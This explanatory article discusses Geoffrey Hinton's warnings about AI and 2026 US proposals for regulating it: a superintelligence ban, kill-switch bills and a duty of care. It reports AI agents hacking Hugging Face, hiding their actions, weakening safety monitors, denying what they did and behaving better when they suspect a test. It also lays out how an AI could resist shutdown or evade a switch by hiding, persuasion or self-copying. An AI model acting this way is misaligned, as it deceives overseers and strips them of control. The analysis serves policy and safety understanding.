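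Hinton prefers to compare AI regulation to a car's steering wheel. He told a Geneva conference in April that opponents of regulation describe it as a brake. *Unregulated AI like speeding with no steering wheel* (Tuoi Tre News, 2026) took its headline from his comparison. The comparison fits awkwardly with his statement on Australian radio that it would be foolish to build systems smarter than people before anyone knows how to control them, because waiting would mean braking. Perhaps he means that regulation should steer most AI but delay superintelligence.

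The most concrete proposal is FDA-style approval before release. Developers would have to produce evidence that a frontier model was safe, and independent evaluators would check it. At present, companies release models and society discovers their problems afterwards. Hinton told *The Atlantic* that senators at the briefing responded well to the FDA comparison. According to 虎嗅网, he came away slightly more optimistic but recognised that the attendees were more worried than Congress as a whole. He gave Amodei's plan for pacing AI development an A, with an A+ for the courage to publish it. Still, he thinks voluntary slowing by companies is better than nothing but not enough.

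Approval before release would not cover a company's internal tests. Hinton pointed out in the October interview that a model sitting in a file does nothing, and that the risk begins when a company runs it to test it. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during such a test, so a regulator that saw models only when they were ready for sale would have been too late. Chan and colleagues suggest requiring outside evaluation before a company uses a model internally. On 13 October Hinton and Yoshua Bengio also joined about 400 scientists in a letter asking for an international body that would set containment standards for models able to hack, and record when containment fails. Constantin reported the letter alongside the *Guardian* interview.

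In the longer term, Hinton hopes for AI that doesn't want to harm people. In 2025 he called for giving models something like "maternal instincts", so that a more intelligent system would care about people as a mother cares about a baby. In July 2026 he advised state legislators to require developers to build in good behaviour. He has since suggested that developers could start by training a model on the kind of conduct they want it to keep, and show it lying and violence only later. At present, models learn from everything together, and developers try to correct the results afterwards.

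It is an interesting idea, but nobody has shown that it would work on a frontier model. A legislature can order companies to submit to inspection within a year, but if it ordered them to build AI that reliably cares about people, they wouldn't yet know how to comply. In the formula, the time needed to comply with that part of Hinton's programme is unknown and could easily exceed all the rest put together.

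## The carbon-dioxide example: harm that nobody asked for

Eight days after the briefing, Hinton gave *The Atlantic* an example of how an AI system could do terrible harm without anyone wanting it to. He imagined an agent told to reduce the carbon dioxide in the atmosphere. In Ma's account of the interview, a moderately intelligent agent would decide that the best way is to get rid of people. A "really smart" one would realise that people wanted less carbon dioxide "in order for people to have a better world to live in", and that getting rid of them was probably not what they intended.

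In Hinton's version of this story, more intelligence corrects the mistake, though people often tell such stories as if it made the mistake worse. He still worries about the smarter system, partly because it might protect its own survival to finish the job, and partly because he doubts it would care about people. "Their main concern is to achieve whatever goal you give them," he said of current systems.

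There is no sign that Hinton used the example in the briefing or when he spoke to reporters afterwards. There is no transcript, so he may have, but the argument he remembered senators liking was the comparison with drug approval.

### Earlier versions

The example dates back to at least 2019, when Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, used it in *The New York Times*. He imagined a superintelligent climate control system given the task of restoring carbon dioxide to preindustrial levels. Its solution was to "reduce the human population to zero". Wells reports in *Could asking A.I. the wrong question lead to humanity’s downfall?* that Russell told the story again on BBC Radio 4 around the time his book *Human Compatible* came out. Russell added that if the designers ruled out killing anyone, the system could persuade people to have fewer children and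 reach the same end more slowly.

Hinton's version of the example, in which a mediocre system makes the mistake, is easier to believe than Russell's, in which the system is superintelligent. A system that could outwit everyone on Earth would presumably notice that nobody wanted this outcome.

The idea is much older. In 1960 the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned that people who give a machine a purpose had better be sure it is the one they want. The Future of Life Institute explains that Russell calls this the King Midas problem, after the king who asked that everything he touched turn to gold and then could not eat. In 2003 the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the example of an AI that turns the planet into paperclips because its job is to make them. The NZ Herald describes two of Russell's other examples. In one, an AI de-acidifies the oceans in a way that uses up so much oxygen that everyone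 suffocates. In the other, an AI gives everyone tumours so that it can test cancer treatments faster.

The computer scientist Iyad Rahwan gave Prospect a less dramatic example that is more useful for thinking about real products. A company asks an AI to sell more IVF treatment, and the AI finds that it can create future customers by encouraging people to put off having children. Nobody dies, sales rise, and the company might never find out why. Russell thinks something similar has already happened with social media, where algorithms that maximise clicks learned to change what people want. Researchers still disagree about how much political damage this did.

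Hinton does not appear to have used the carbon-dioxide example before September 2026. In a 2023 PBS interview, *Godfather of AI discusses dangers the developing technologies pose to society*, he used the example of getting to the airport. He explained that anyone with that goal creates a smaller goal of finding a taxi, and that an AI able to set its own smaller goals would soon notice some that people might not like.

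### How the worst plan can get the best score

A *misspecified objective* is a goal that omits something its author cares about, so that achieving it can do harm. In the carbon-dioxide example, the goal omits everything except the concentration of carbon dioxide. The system generates possible plans, predicts how much each would lower that concentration, and picks the one with the largest predicted reduction.

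Here are three plans with invented numbers. The cut in carbon dioxide is in parts per million, welfare is in arbitrary points, and the last column adds the two.

| Plan | Cut in carbon dioxide | Effect on human welfare | Score on carbon alone | Score with welfare added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move to clean energy over 30 years | 60 | +10 | 60 | 70 |
| Shut off all fossil fuels next year | 90 | −50 | 90 | 40 |
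| Remove all people | 120 | −1,000 | 120 | −880 |

If the system ranks options only by carbon dioxide, removing all people comes first. It can reach this result without hostility towards people, because the calculation does not include their deaths. Adding welfare to the calculation reverses the ranking.

Adding welfare to the score fixes the problem only if welfare counts heavily enough. Let the score be the carbon cut plus *w* times the effect on welfare, with *w* equal to 1 in the last column. If *w* is below about 0.03, removing everyone still scores highest. Between about 0.03 and 0.5, the highest score goes to the sudden shutdown of fossil fuels, which would cause enormous suffering. The sensible plan scores highest only when *w* is above 0.5. So the designers have to include welfare and get its weight roughly right, with no obvious way to convert parts per million into human lives.

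*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) gives a more everyday example. A restaurant agent has a budget for ingredients, and its trainers have taught it to care about both the number of meals it serves and customer satisfaction. It has accurate data on both. For some ways of trading one off against the other, its best plan is still to serve as many meals as possible and give up on satisfaction completely.

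Designers could forbid the worst plans instead of weighing them, but someone would have to anticipate each loophole before the system finds it, which gets harder as the system improves at finding them. Suppose designers ban killing, but a fourth plan, persuading everyone to stop having children, would cut carbon dioxide by 110. If plans are scored on carbon alone, that plan now scores highest.

Another approach is to judge how a system gets its result as well as the result. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) calls a reward "consequentialist" if it depends only on the outcome. The carbon score fits this definition, but would not if it also penalised acting without permission. This approach seems promising because "ask before doing anything drastic" is much shorter than a list of everything people value, though the system must still recognise what counts as drastic.

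The example also depends on the system being able to carry out the plan. If a chatbot merely listed "remove all people" as its top suggestion, that would be alarming, but someone would read the suggestion and reject it. Hinton's story explains how a motive for catastrophe could arise by accident, but not how an AI would get the means to act on it.

### A proof about incomplete objectives

Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell worked out what happens in general when an objective leaves things out. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2021), they describe the world by a list of *L* attributes that people value, and give a machine an objective that mentions only *J* of them, where *J* is smaller than *L*. They assume that:

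- people always prefer more of each attribute if nothing else changes
- resources are limited, so that beyond some point more of one attribute means less of another
- each attribute has a floor below which it cannot fall
- the machine's score always rises with the attributes in its objective, and the machine keeps looking for a higher score.

Their first theorem is that if this process settles down, every attribute missing from the objective ends up at its floor. The machine would not stop while a missing attribute was still above its floor, because it could lower that attribute a little, spend the freed resources on something the objective includes, and get a higher score.

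For example, suppose there are 10 units of resources to divide between clean air and everything else, and people's true well-being is the two amounts multiplied together. They start with 2 units of clean air and 8 of everything else, so well-being is 16. A machine that maximises only clean air first moves to 5 and 5, which raises well-being to 25, and everyone would think it was working very well. It then continues to 8 and 2, where well-being is back to 16, and finally to 10 and 0, where it is zero.

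The theorem does not by itself imply disaster, because if well-being were the sum of the two amounts, it would stay at 10 throughout. A second theorem covers when the outcome is bad. Roughly, well-being can fall below any given level if a missing attribute can drop far enough and gains elsewhere cannot make up for the loss. Human survival is plainly such an attribute, though for most people a nice garden is not.

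The proof is sound, but it concerns an optimiser that never stops, has a fixed objective and can move resources freely. The NeurIPS machine-learning conference accepted *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020), but its reviewers' concerns included how well the results applied to real-world settings at the time, according to the overall assessment on the paper's NeurIPS page. That doubt has less force now because the systems of 2026 act on the world far more than those of 2020 did. It still has some force because no company gives a language model a single number to optimise and lets it run forever.

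The paper also proposes solutions, which one NeurIPS reviewer summarized as a machine that limits its impact on the rest of the world and one that works slowly enough for people to correct it. In the clean-air example, a person who stopped the machine at 5 and 5 would get the best possible result. An incomplete objective is therefore much less dangerous when people can interrupt the machine and change its instructions.

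### Why shutdown and control come into it

A system with a fixed objective may have a reason to prevent its own shutdown. Suppose an agent expects to cut carbon dioxide by 60 parts per million if it keeps running, and there is a 10% chance that someone shuts it down before it starts. Its expected result is 54. If disabling the off switch takes effort equivalent to losing 1 part per million, the expected result becomes 59, so the agent does better by disabling the switch. In IEEE Spectrum's *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong*, Russell argues that a superintelligent machine would resist shutdown without any fear of death, simply because it knows it would otherwise fail at its task.

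The same reasoning applies to goals that have nothing to do with carbon dioxide. A system that cures diseases or sells insurance also achieves more if it keeps running, and it usually achieves more with additional money, computing power and influence. So many of the thousands of different goals people might give AI systems would lead to similar intermediate goals. Hinton was already making this argument about control in 2023, in remarks that MIT Sloan reported. He worried that somebody would sooner or later give AI systems the ability to create subgoals, and noted that ChatGPT could already do so to some extent. By 2026 companies were promoting this ability as a reason to buy their agents.

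A system may also come to treat a means to its goal as an end in itself. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) shows how a small error in the reward can cause this. Suppose reaching the real goal gives a reward of *M*, followed by a long period with no reward. If each cycle takes 100 steps, the system averages about *M*/100 per step. Suppose the designers also mistakenly give it *M*/20 for every step it spends at a useful halfway point. Staying there yields about five times as much reward as repeatedly going for the goal, so the policy that maximizes reward never reaches the goal.

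This doesn't mean that every AI system will try to seize power. An agent that books taxis would gain almost nothing from controlling the electricity grid, and it might fail to book the taxi if someone caught it trying. More resources help with most goals, but a system has reason to seize them only if the expected benefit outweighs the effort and risk. That is more likely when the goal is large and open-ended, such as fixing the climate, and when the system is capable enough to get away with it.

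Designers can also change the calculation by penalizing tampering. If the agent lost 20 points for tampering with the switch, disabling it would give only 39, and the agent would leave it alone. But the penalty has to cover every way of preventing shutdown, and Hinton expects a clever system to talk its operators out of using the switch, which may not look like tampering. Russell prefers a machine that is uncertain about what people want and learns it by watching and interacting with them. Such a machine has some reason to accept shutdown, because a person reaching for the switch is evidence that it has misunderstood what they want.

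### Whether an AI that understands people would do this

Critics have complained for years that the machines in these stories are not very intelligent, since anything capable of managing the planet's climate would surely know that people don't want to die to reduce carbon dioxide. The complaint has become more convincing since Russell wrote in 2019, when it was still natural to picture an AI as a program that pursues whatever numerical target someone typed in. Today's language models learned from vast amounts of human writing and are rather good at inferring unstated wishes. When asked how to reduce carbon dioxide, they suggest solar power and heat pumps.

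Language models mostly produce the kinds of answers and actions that their training reinforced. They do not usually search through every conceivable plan for the one with the highest score. Developers also put a lot of effort into training them to refuse harmful requests.

The usual reply is that knowing what somebody wants is different from wanting it. Biologists know that evolution favoured people who left many descendants, yet they still use contraception. A tax adviser may know exactly what legislators intended and still recommend the loophole. Hinton's really smart AI understands that people want a better world to live in, but the worry is that this might not affect what it does.

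This indifference is different from ignorance, which is probably the more common problem at present. *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (2026) describes how ignorance arises when people use AI agents to write software. A user's prompt captures only part of their intention, leaving out whatever seemed too obvious to mention and the options they had already rejected. An agent can then follow the prompt exactly and still violate the intention. More intelligence and asking the user a question both help with this, but not with an agent that knows what the user meant and takes the shortcut anyway.

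The paper also cites a proof by Skalse and colleagues that, outside trivial cases, an imperfect stand-in for a goal always allows some strategy that raises the measured score while making the true result worse. The proof does not establish whether a particular model would find or use that strategy.

The reply to the critics shows that a model could understand what people want without caring about it, but not that current models are like this. Training might also produce a model that mostly cares about people, or that reliably behaves as though it did. Nobody can yet establish Hinton's claim that AI's main concern is not our well-being, because nobody can read a model's main concern from its weights, and the best evidence for now is how the models behave.

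### What current models have done

Some of the evidence looks a lot like the carbon-dioxide example on a small scale. In October 2026 OpenAI described cases in which its agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's own safety monitoring, which nobody had asked them to do. OpenAI thought the agents might simply have been too persistent in a benign way, but said it had no satisfying explanation. One of the agents also denied what it had done, which is harder to explain as a misunderstanding, although models also make false statements about their work for more ordinary reasons.

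Hinton pointed *The Atlantic* to the Hugging Face break-in. The agents' efforts to hide their actions from researchers are better evidence for his argument than the hacking, because hiding them was not part of the assignment. Ma adds that on 25 September OpenAI disclosed more hacks by its agents, some of which happened after the company had added safeguards in response to the July incident. The problem extends beyond OpenAI. Irwin mentions a report from the UK government's AI Security Institute in which an Anthropic model took on "multiple fake identities".

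Anthropic reported more encouraging results in November 2026 from tests in a deliberately weakened sandbox (an environment meant to isolate a model from other systems). Its newest model used passwords or files from outside the sandbox in only a few per cent of scenarios, compared with well over a third for an earlier model. This counts against the idea that such behaviour must get worse as models become more capable. It also fits Hinton's example, in which the smarter agent makes fewer mistakes from taking instructions too literally.

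The true rate in ordinary use is probably far lower than the few per cent of scenarios in a weakened sandbox, but companies run agents on a very large scale. If a company ran 10 million jobs a day and one in 100,000 went wrong in this way, it would have 100 incidents every day and would have to find the few that weren't trivial.

None of this is direct evidence of catastrophe. The agents were pursuing small goals, such as getting test answers or finishing a task, and they used computer systems in unauthorised ways to achieve them. Their behaviour is good evidence that an agent can choose harmful means that nobody requested, but much weaker evidence about whether an agent would accept mass death as a means. Developers train models much harder against hurting people than against using a password without permission, so a model that misuses a password might still refuse to hurt anyone. However,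 no current agent has had a workable plan for removing humanity available to it, so it is not very reassuring that none has chosen one.

The same new model said more often than Anthropic's other recent models that it suspected it was being tested. If a model behaves better when it suspects a test, some of the decline in Anthropic's rates may disappear in ordinary use. Anthropic acknowledges that such suspicion makes the model's real-world behaviour harder to predict.

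## The rules on offer: a ban, shutdown powers and a duty of care

Members of Congress who wanted to act on AI in September 2026 disagreed about what the law should do. Sanders and Casar wanted to ban superintelligence. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, and separately Senator John Kennedy, wanted a guaranteed way to switch an AI system off. Senators Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune were negotiating a narrower bill on catastrophic risks. The proposals differ most in who could decide that a system has to stop, and how early.

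### A ban on superintelligence

Sanders and Casar announced their bill on 3 September, the day OpenAI launched Astra. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) described Sanders as the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban on superintelligence. Sanders and Casar unveiled the legislation itself on 23 September, a week after the briefing.

Sanders and Casar, in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, their summary of the bill, define superintelligence in two ways. An AI system would count if it met either test:

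- It matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of domains or tasks, or someone could easily modify it to do so.
- It is capable enough to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, including by overthrowing or undermining the US government.

The first test is much broader than the usual meaning of superintelligence because it includes systems that only "match" people. Most researchers would call a system that matched people across many fields artificial general intelligence, or AGI. Axios noted that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had said Astra could be powerful enough to qualify as AGI. If Brockman was right, the permanent ban might cover a product already on sale. The summary also does not specify whether "human" performance means that of an average adult or of the best expert in each field, which are very different standards. Cappelletti's Associated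 Press report, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026), described only a system that "exceeds" human ability, which made the ban sound narrower than it does in the sponsors' own wording.

The bill would also ban systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics". According to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), these include the capacity to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, and to modify the system's own functions. Current models have already deceived people in safety tests, so a strict reading could outlaw most of them. But the idea behind the list is sensible, because regulators need warning signs that appear before superintelligence does. Inspectors can also test whether a model gives useful help with a pathogen, whereas there is no agreed test for superintelligence.

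The ban would be permanent, but the bill would also pause advanced AI development until a new cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules and set up a process for reviewing models. After that, developers would have to submit plans before building an advanced system and get the department's approval before releasing it to the public. The department would monitor frontier systems throughout their life cycles and supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities and the destruction of any superintelligence built despite the ban. Individuals who broke the rules could go to prison for up to 20 years. Companies would face the "corporate death penalty", which usually means dissolving a company or taking away its right to do business.

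A president who dislikes a regulation can normally weaken it by being slow to appoint officials and write rules. Under this bill, delay would keep the pause in force, so companies that wanted to resume development would press the government to set up its regulator quickly.

Sanders and Casar have a good argument for a ban that doesn't depend on estimating the odds of extinction. In *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, published by Sanders's office, they point out that AI companies have already accepted the principle of stopping when they can't keep their systems safe. Meta said in 2025 that it would "stop development", and OpenAI that it would "halt further development", if their systems outgrew their ability to operate them safely. Anthropic had made a similar commitment in 2023. Sanders argued that company leaders now admit they are losing control,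 so the condition has been met, but none of them has stopped. A law would hold every company to the promise at once, so a careful company could no longer use the excuse that stopping would only hand the lead to a careless one. Casar told reporters that relying on companies' own tolerance for risk "is not how this works in any other industry."

Some people inside the industry agreed. Cappelletti quotes Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, who thought superintelligence might turn out very well or very badly and objected to "playing such games" with it. Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind speaking for himself, thought existential catastrophe was the most likely outcome of the current path.

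An American ban would not bind China. Casar acknowledged that some people, including some in the technology industry, opposed a mandatory domestic pause without an international agreement. The bill would make such agreements US policy, backed by export controls, and Sanders compared the task to Ronald Reagan's nuclear negotiations with Mikhail Gorbachev. Those negotiations showed that rivals can agree on limits when both fear the same disaster. But checking from outside whether a data centre was training a forbidden model would be harder than counting missiles.

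Some natural allies also thought the bill went too far. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI, told Roll Call that the sponsors deserved credit but that "a more measured approach" was necessary.

### Tegmark's alternative: approval before release

Tegmark's "FDA for AI" would be more permissive than the Sanders–Casar ban in one respect. The developer would bear the burden of proof, as a drug company does, but could in principle win approval for a superintelligence by showing that it was safe. The ban would make the system illegal regardless of the evidence.

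This difference might not matter much for the next few years, since nobody knows what convincing evidence about a superintelligence would look like. For ordinary frontier models the two proposals are nearly the same, because the Sanders–Casar bill also requires federal approval before release. Representative Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, had offered a plan in between. According to Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*, it included certification of new models, liability and criminal penalties for companies, and a new federal agency.

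The FDA aims to decide on a standard application for a new drug in roughly ten months to a year. If approving a frontier model took that long, the model could be well behind the state of the art by the time of the decision. Developers would strongly oppose such a delay, though some safety advocates would welcome it. A regulator could go faster, but only by relying more on tests that the developer had run itself.

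American drug law requires a company to apply to the FDA before it first tries an experimental drug on people, and the agency has 30 days to stop the trial. People who invoke the FDA usually mean a later step, approval before sale. An AI version of the trial rule would require a developer to get permission before running a powerful new model in a test where a mistake could affect other people's computers. Such a rule would have let a regulator ask whether the test environment was secure before the test that led to the Hugging Face break-in. The Sanders–Casar requirement to submit plans before development is closer to this rule than approval at release is.

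### The AI Kill Switch Act

A *shutdown power*, or kill switch, is a legal power to order an AI system stopped, together with a duty on its developer to be able to stop it. Lieu, a California Democrat, and Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced their bill to create one on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had attacked Hugging Face. The text of the House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) has a drafting stamp of 13 July, eight days before the disclosure, so the break-in can't have been quite the trigger that The Next Web's *A rogue AI hacked Hugging Face. Now Congress wants a kill switch* called it. The bill was drafted with other cases in mind, though the incident made it timely.

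The Secretary of Homeland Security would hold the power, acting through the director of the department's cybersecurity agency and after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. To use it, the secretary would have to determine that a "covered incident" had occurred. There are four kinds:

- An AI system, or someone else, sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut the system down.
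- The system does something its developer or operator did not intend, and at least 10 people die or the economic damage reaches $100 million.
- The system conceals a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- The system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, which the bill calls a loss-of-control scenario. Examples include changing its own safety restrictions and gaining access to its own weights without permission.

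Only one of these requires anyone to have suffered harm. Tom's Hardware's *Kill switches for most powerful AI models proposed by Bipartisan bill* reported that the government could act when a model "causes catastrophic harm", which considerably understates the power. Some supporters overstated it. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation, which campaigns for AI regulation, said the government could act when a deployed system posed a credible risk of catastrophe. Under the bill, an emergency order requires an incident that has already happened. Evidence of a "credible risk" appears only in a passage on the gradual measures that the secretary must consider asking companies to prepare.

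Developers would have to be able to stop the model from producing output, cut off users' access, suspend particular accounts, and shut the system down. They would also have to report a covered incident within 15 days of learning of it. Any order from the secretary would have to be proportionate to the incident, so it might only suspend some accounts. The company would have to preserve the model's weights and records, warn its users where practicable, and confirm that it had complied, which the government would verify.

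A company would have 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider, but the order would stay in force in the meantime. If the secretary did not answer within five days, the request would count as denied. The company could also go to the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days.

A company that defied an order could be fined up to $20 million a day. A company just above the bill's revenue threshold of $500 million a year takes in about $1.4 million a day, so the maximum fine would be ruinous. A company with revenue of $50 billion a year takes in about $137 million a day and could pay the maximum daily fine with three and a half hours of sales. For a company that size, the main threat would be the bill's other remedy, which lets the attorney general ask a court to intervene.

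*Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), from Rep. Ted Lieu's office, argues that the bill is needed because AI systems increasingly take actions instead of answering questions, and no law requires the companies that run the most powerful ones to be able to stop them. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network made the economic argument, saying "Brakes are the reason cars go fast." A bank or a hospital might trust an agent with more important work if it knew that somebody could reliably stop it. Lieu's office also cites a poll by the AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group, in which 86% of voters supported the requirement. People tend to say yes when asked whether dangerous machines should have an off switch, so the poll probably reflects the appeal of the idea more than support for this bill.

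The Next Web objected that the Trump administration would decide when to use the switch. A government could misuse this power against a company it disliked, and a shutdown order would take effect before any judge reviewed it. But the government has already found another way to shut down models. Lieu's office complained that the Commerce Department had awkwardly used an export law to shut down Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 because of their hacking abilities. The bill would at least add a defined finding, a report to Congress and a timetable for appeals.

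The gaps in the bill's coverage are a more serious problem. Incidents during "red-teaming or other structured testing" do not count, and OpenAI's models were taking a test when they attacked Hugging Face. On a plain reading, the bill might not have allowed an order in that case, though Lieu's office said it "addresses the problems caused by" the break-in. A government lawyer could reply that red-teaming has to take place in a controlled environment, and that this one stopped being controlled when the models got out. But the bill doesn't define "other structured testing", so OpenAI would have had a decent argument.

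The bill also leaves out some developers. It applies only to companies that sell access to systems trained with more than $100 million worth of computing power and earn at least $500 million a year from those sales. A well-funded laboratory that built a far more capable system but sold nothing would be exempt. Rep. Ted Lieu's office confirmed that the bill as written would not affect open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The developer of such a model cannot shut down the copies other people have downloaded.

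Elsewhere the definitions are too broad. A coding agent that cheats on a customer's software test is pursuing a goal its operator did not intend, which on a literal reading is a loss-of-control scenario. A company with a hundred such incidents a day would have to report them all, and the few reports that mattered could easily get lost.

### Kennedy's emergency button and Paul's objection

Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act was simpler. Anadolu Agency's *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026), which drew on reporting by *The Hill*, quotes him saying that anyone who sells an advanced AI model in the United States must give it a kill switch. Companies would be responsible for using it, not the government. The News International described a bill that would let the government shut AI down, but Kennedy's own account is the better source.

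So the developer would have to build the switch and would decide when to press it, and Kennedy described no finding that would require a company to do so. This avoids the House bill's risk of political misuse, but it leaves the decision with the people who would lose the most money by stopping. In the wiki episode, OpenAI had known for weeks what its agents were doing and had not thought it worth reporting, and having a switch would not have changed its view of how serious this was.

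Kennedy asked the Senate to pass the bill by unanimous consent, which passes a measure without a vote unless any senator objects. He warned that recursive self-improvement could, at worst, produce a model beyond effective human control, and said there was a real risk of a model becoming "the Terminator". According to The News International, he did not expect senators to get off their "ice-cold lazy butts" and pass a broader law.

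Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, objected, which was enough to stop the bill. He said Congress should understand the technology better before imposing such a broad requirement. "Are doctors going to have to build a kill switch into drug prescription analysis?" he asked. He proposed a bipartisan committee to study superintelligent AI and possible safeguards. Kennedy refused because he said another study could mean more delay.

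Paul's example is weaker than it sounds, because Kennedy was talking about advanced models. The duty would fall on the company that sold the model, not on a doctor who used it. The House bill's thresholds show how a law can explicitly exclude small developers. Shutdown powers do raise a related problem, because switching off a frontier model would also switch off any hospital prescription software that runs on it. The House bill addresses this by requiring the secretary to consider the risk to critical infrastructure and the option of moving essential services to a backup or an earlier version of the model.

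Paul had a stronger argument about procedure. Unanimous consent would have passed the bill through the Senate without a committee hearing or an amendment. He told reporters the next day that it would be "crazy" to regulate a whole industry in a single day on the Senate floor, according to Fox News' *Rand Paul clashes with fellow Republican over AI ‘kill switch’* (2026). Kennedy might have replied that his bill regulated one feature of a few companies' products, and that he sought unanimous consent because he could not get the bill through the ordinary process. Kennedy told Fox News that he saw "no appetite in my caucus to do anything".

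The exchange took place on Wednesday 16 September, the same day as the briefing. Stanciuc (2026), in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*, had reported the plan the day before. Fox News places Paul's objection on Wednesday night, and Touchberry (2026), in *John Kennedy's AI ‘kill switch’ bill killed by Rand Paul*, had published the story by 7:18 that evening, Washington time. The News International wrongly refers to "Tuesday's fight". HuffPost Greece's AI-generated summary wrongly has Paul objecting to a proposal by Hinton. The date alone doesn't disprove this, but the bill was Kennedy's and he had planned his request before Hinton spoke.

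### Whether a switch would still work

Hinton told CNN that a kill switch would not hold up in the long run, and his main worry was AI's ability to persuade people. When the House bill appeared, Semafor raised the more technical worries that a capable model might copy itself elsewhere, hide its motives or disable the switch.

Even if a shutdown switch might not work in the long run, it is still worth having because it can help with the systems that exist now. OpenAI regained control of its agents in July. Current models run on large clusters of specialised computers that a company can turn off, and nobody has shown that a model can talk a whole organisation out of doing so.

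A shutdown works only if somebody notices the problem, somebody decides to act, and the switch works. Suppose, for illustration, that a company notices 80% of serious incidents in time, decides to stop the system in 90% of those cases, and has a switch that works 95% of the time. It would stop about 68% of serious incidents. A perfect switch would raise that figure only to 72%, while perfect monitoring would raise it to about 86%.

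An AI could undermine the first stage by hiding, the second by persuasion, and the third by copying itself or by sabotage. The first stage looks weakest today. Sanders's office said OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover that its agents had got onto the internet and were sending one another messages. The kill switch bills mostly address the third stage, though the House bill also makes concealment from a monitoring system grounds for an order.

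Sam Altman said OpenAI was developing automatic shut-off systems, The News International reported. These could meet part of Hinton's objection, because a model would have no person to talk out of shutting it down if the shut-off triggered automatically on certain behaviour. A clever model could still try to avoid detection, so the systems would depend on good monitoring. False alarms would also be more harmful, since no person would be there to overrule them.

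The reply therefore works for a while, but nobody knows for how long. If Hinton is right about how quickly AI is improving, a shutdown switch could stop being reliable soon after Congress requires one.

### A duty of care

The third approach, a *duty of care*, would leave companies free to build and release models but legally oblige them to take reasonable steps against specified harms. The News International reported that senators were negotiating a bill of this kind, which would require developers to avoid catastrophic risks and let federal authorities seek injunctions (court orders requiring or forbidding an action) against dangerous models.

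These were presumably the talks between Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, and two Republicans, Cruz of Texas and Thune, the majority leader. Gold's sources called their bill the only viable option before 2027. Part of the reason is that Cruz chairs the Commerce Committee, where the talks were taking place, and Thune largely decides what the Senate votes on. AI companies and advocacy groups were already commenting on a draft, but the senators had not published it, so its exact terms were uncertain.

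"Reasonable steps" sounds vague, but American courts have applied the idea for a long time. In 1947 the judge Learned Hand suggested a test that law students still learn. If a precaution costs *B*, and it would prevent a loss of size *L* with probability *P*, a party who skips it is negligent when

*B* < *P* × *L*

Suppose a safeguard costs $50 million and lowers the chance of a $100 billion disaster by 0.1 percentage points. The expected saving is $100 million, so the developer should pay for it. If the safeguard lowers the chance by only 0.01 points, the expected saving is $10 million and the developer may leave it out. The senators' bill might define the duty differently, but under any version, nobody could measure the probability of a catastrophe that has never happened, and honest experts on AI risk disagree by far more than the factor of ten between these two examples.

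A duty of care has the advantage of flexibility, because what counts as reasonable changes with the technology, whereas a statute that listed required safeguards in 2026 might be out of date in 2027. The government can also enforce the duty before anyone gets hurt, provided it can seek an injunction instead of waiting to sue for damages.

To get an injunction, the government has to persuade a judge first, whereas the House bill's kill switch lets the secretary give the order and the company appeal afterwards. Going to a judge first protects companies from a hostile administration, but it is slower. In an emergency, judges can issue temporary orders within a day or so, though they would have to rule on a technical dispute in which the company holds most of the evidence.

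Gold and Wu (2026) report in *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress* that OpenAI was the most supportive of the Senate talks. Chris Lehane, its chief global affairs officer, wrote that Congress should have "a bias toward meaningful action over policy perfection" and act before it adjourned. That is reasonable for anyone who takes Hinton's deadline seriously, since a modest law in force may be worth more than an excellent one that never passes. It also suits OpenAI, which would face no pause and need no licence.

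Gold and Wu reported that Anthropic, Democrats and AI safety groups were sceptical because they feared the industry would police itself. The fear makes sense if a court judges what is "reasonable" by what other developers do. There are only a handful of frontier companies, and if all of them skip an expensive safeguard, each can argue that it did no less than the others.

The range of harms a law covers could matter even more than the standard of care. Cruz wrote on X that the talks concerned "catastrophic risks involving biological or nuclear threats". A law limited to those threats would make developers try to stop their models from helping anyone build such weapons, but it might not apply to agents that break into other companies' computers and hide the evidence. Klobuchar's description, "commonsense guardrails to address the risks posed by AI systems", could cover much more.

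### Comparing the proposals

The table sets out who could stop an AI system under each proposal, and when.

| Proposal | Who could stop a system | At what point | When it would start to bind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sanders–Casar ban | Department of Artificial Intelligence | Before development and before release | The pause would start at once |
| "FDA for AI" | A regulator | Before release | When the regulator is ready |
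| AI Kill Switch Act | Secretary of Homeland Security | After an incident outside testing | Rules due within 90 days |
| AI Emergency Button Act | The developer | Whenever it chose to | Uncertain |
| Duty of care | A federal judge | When the government proves its case | Uncertain |

An underrated advantage of the ban is that it would take effect before the government writes the rules, whereas a regulator normally has to exist before it can restrain anyone. Suppose again that AI becomes dangerous at the end of 2028 and that Congress needs three months to pass a law. If the agency and the companies then need a year to prepare, Congress has to start by the end of September 2027. With a pause that binds on passage, it could start as late as the end of September 2028. But three months is a very optimistic estimate for this bill, which Cappelletti said faced "long odds" in a Republican Congress.

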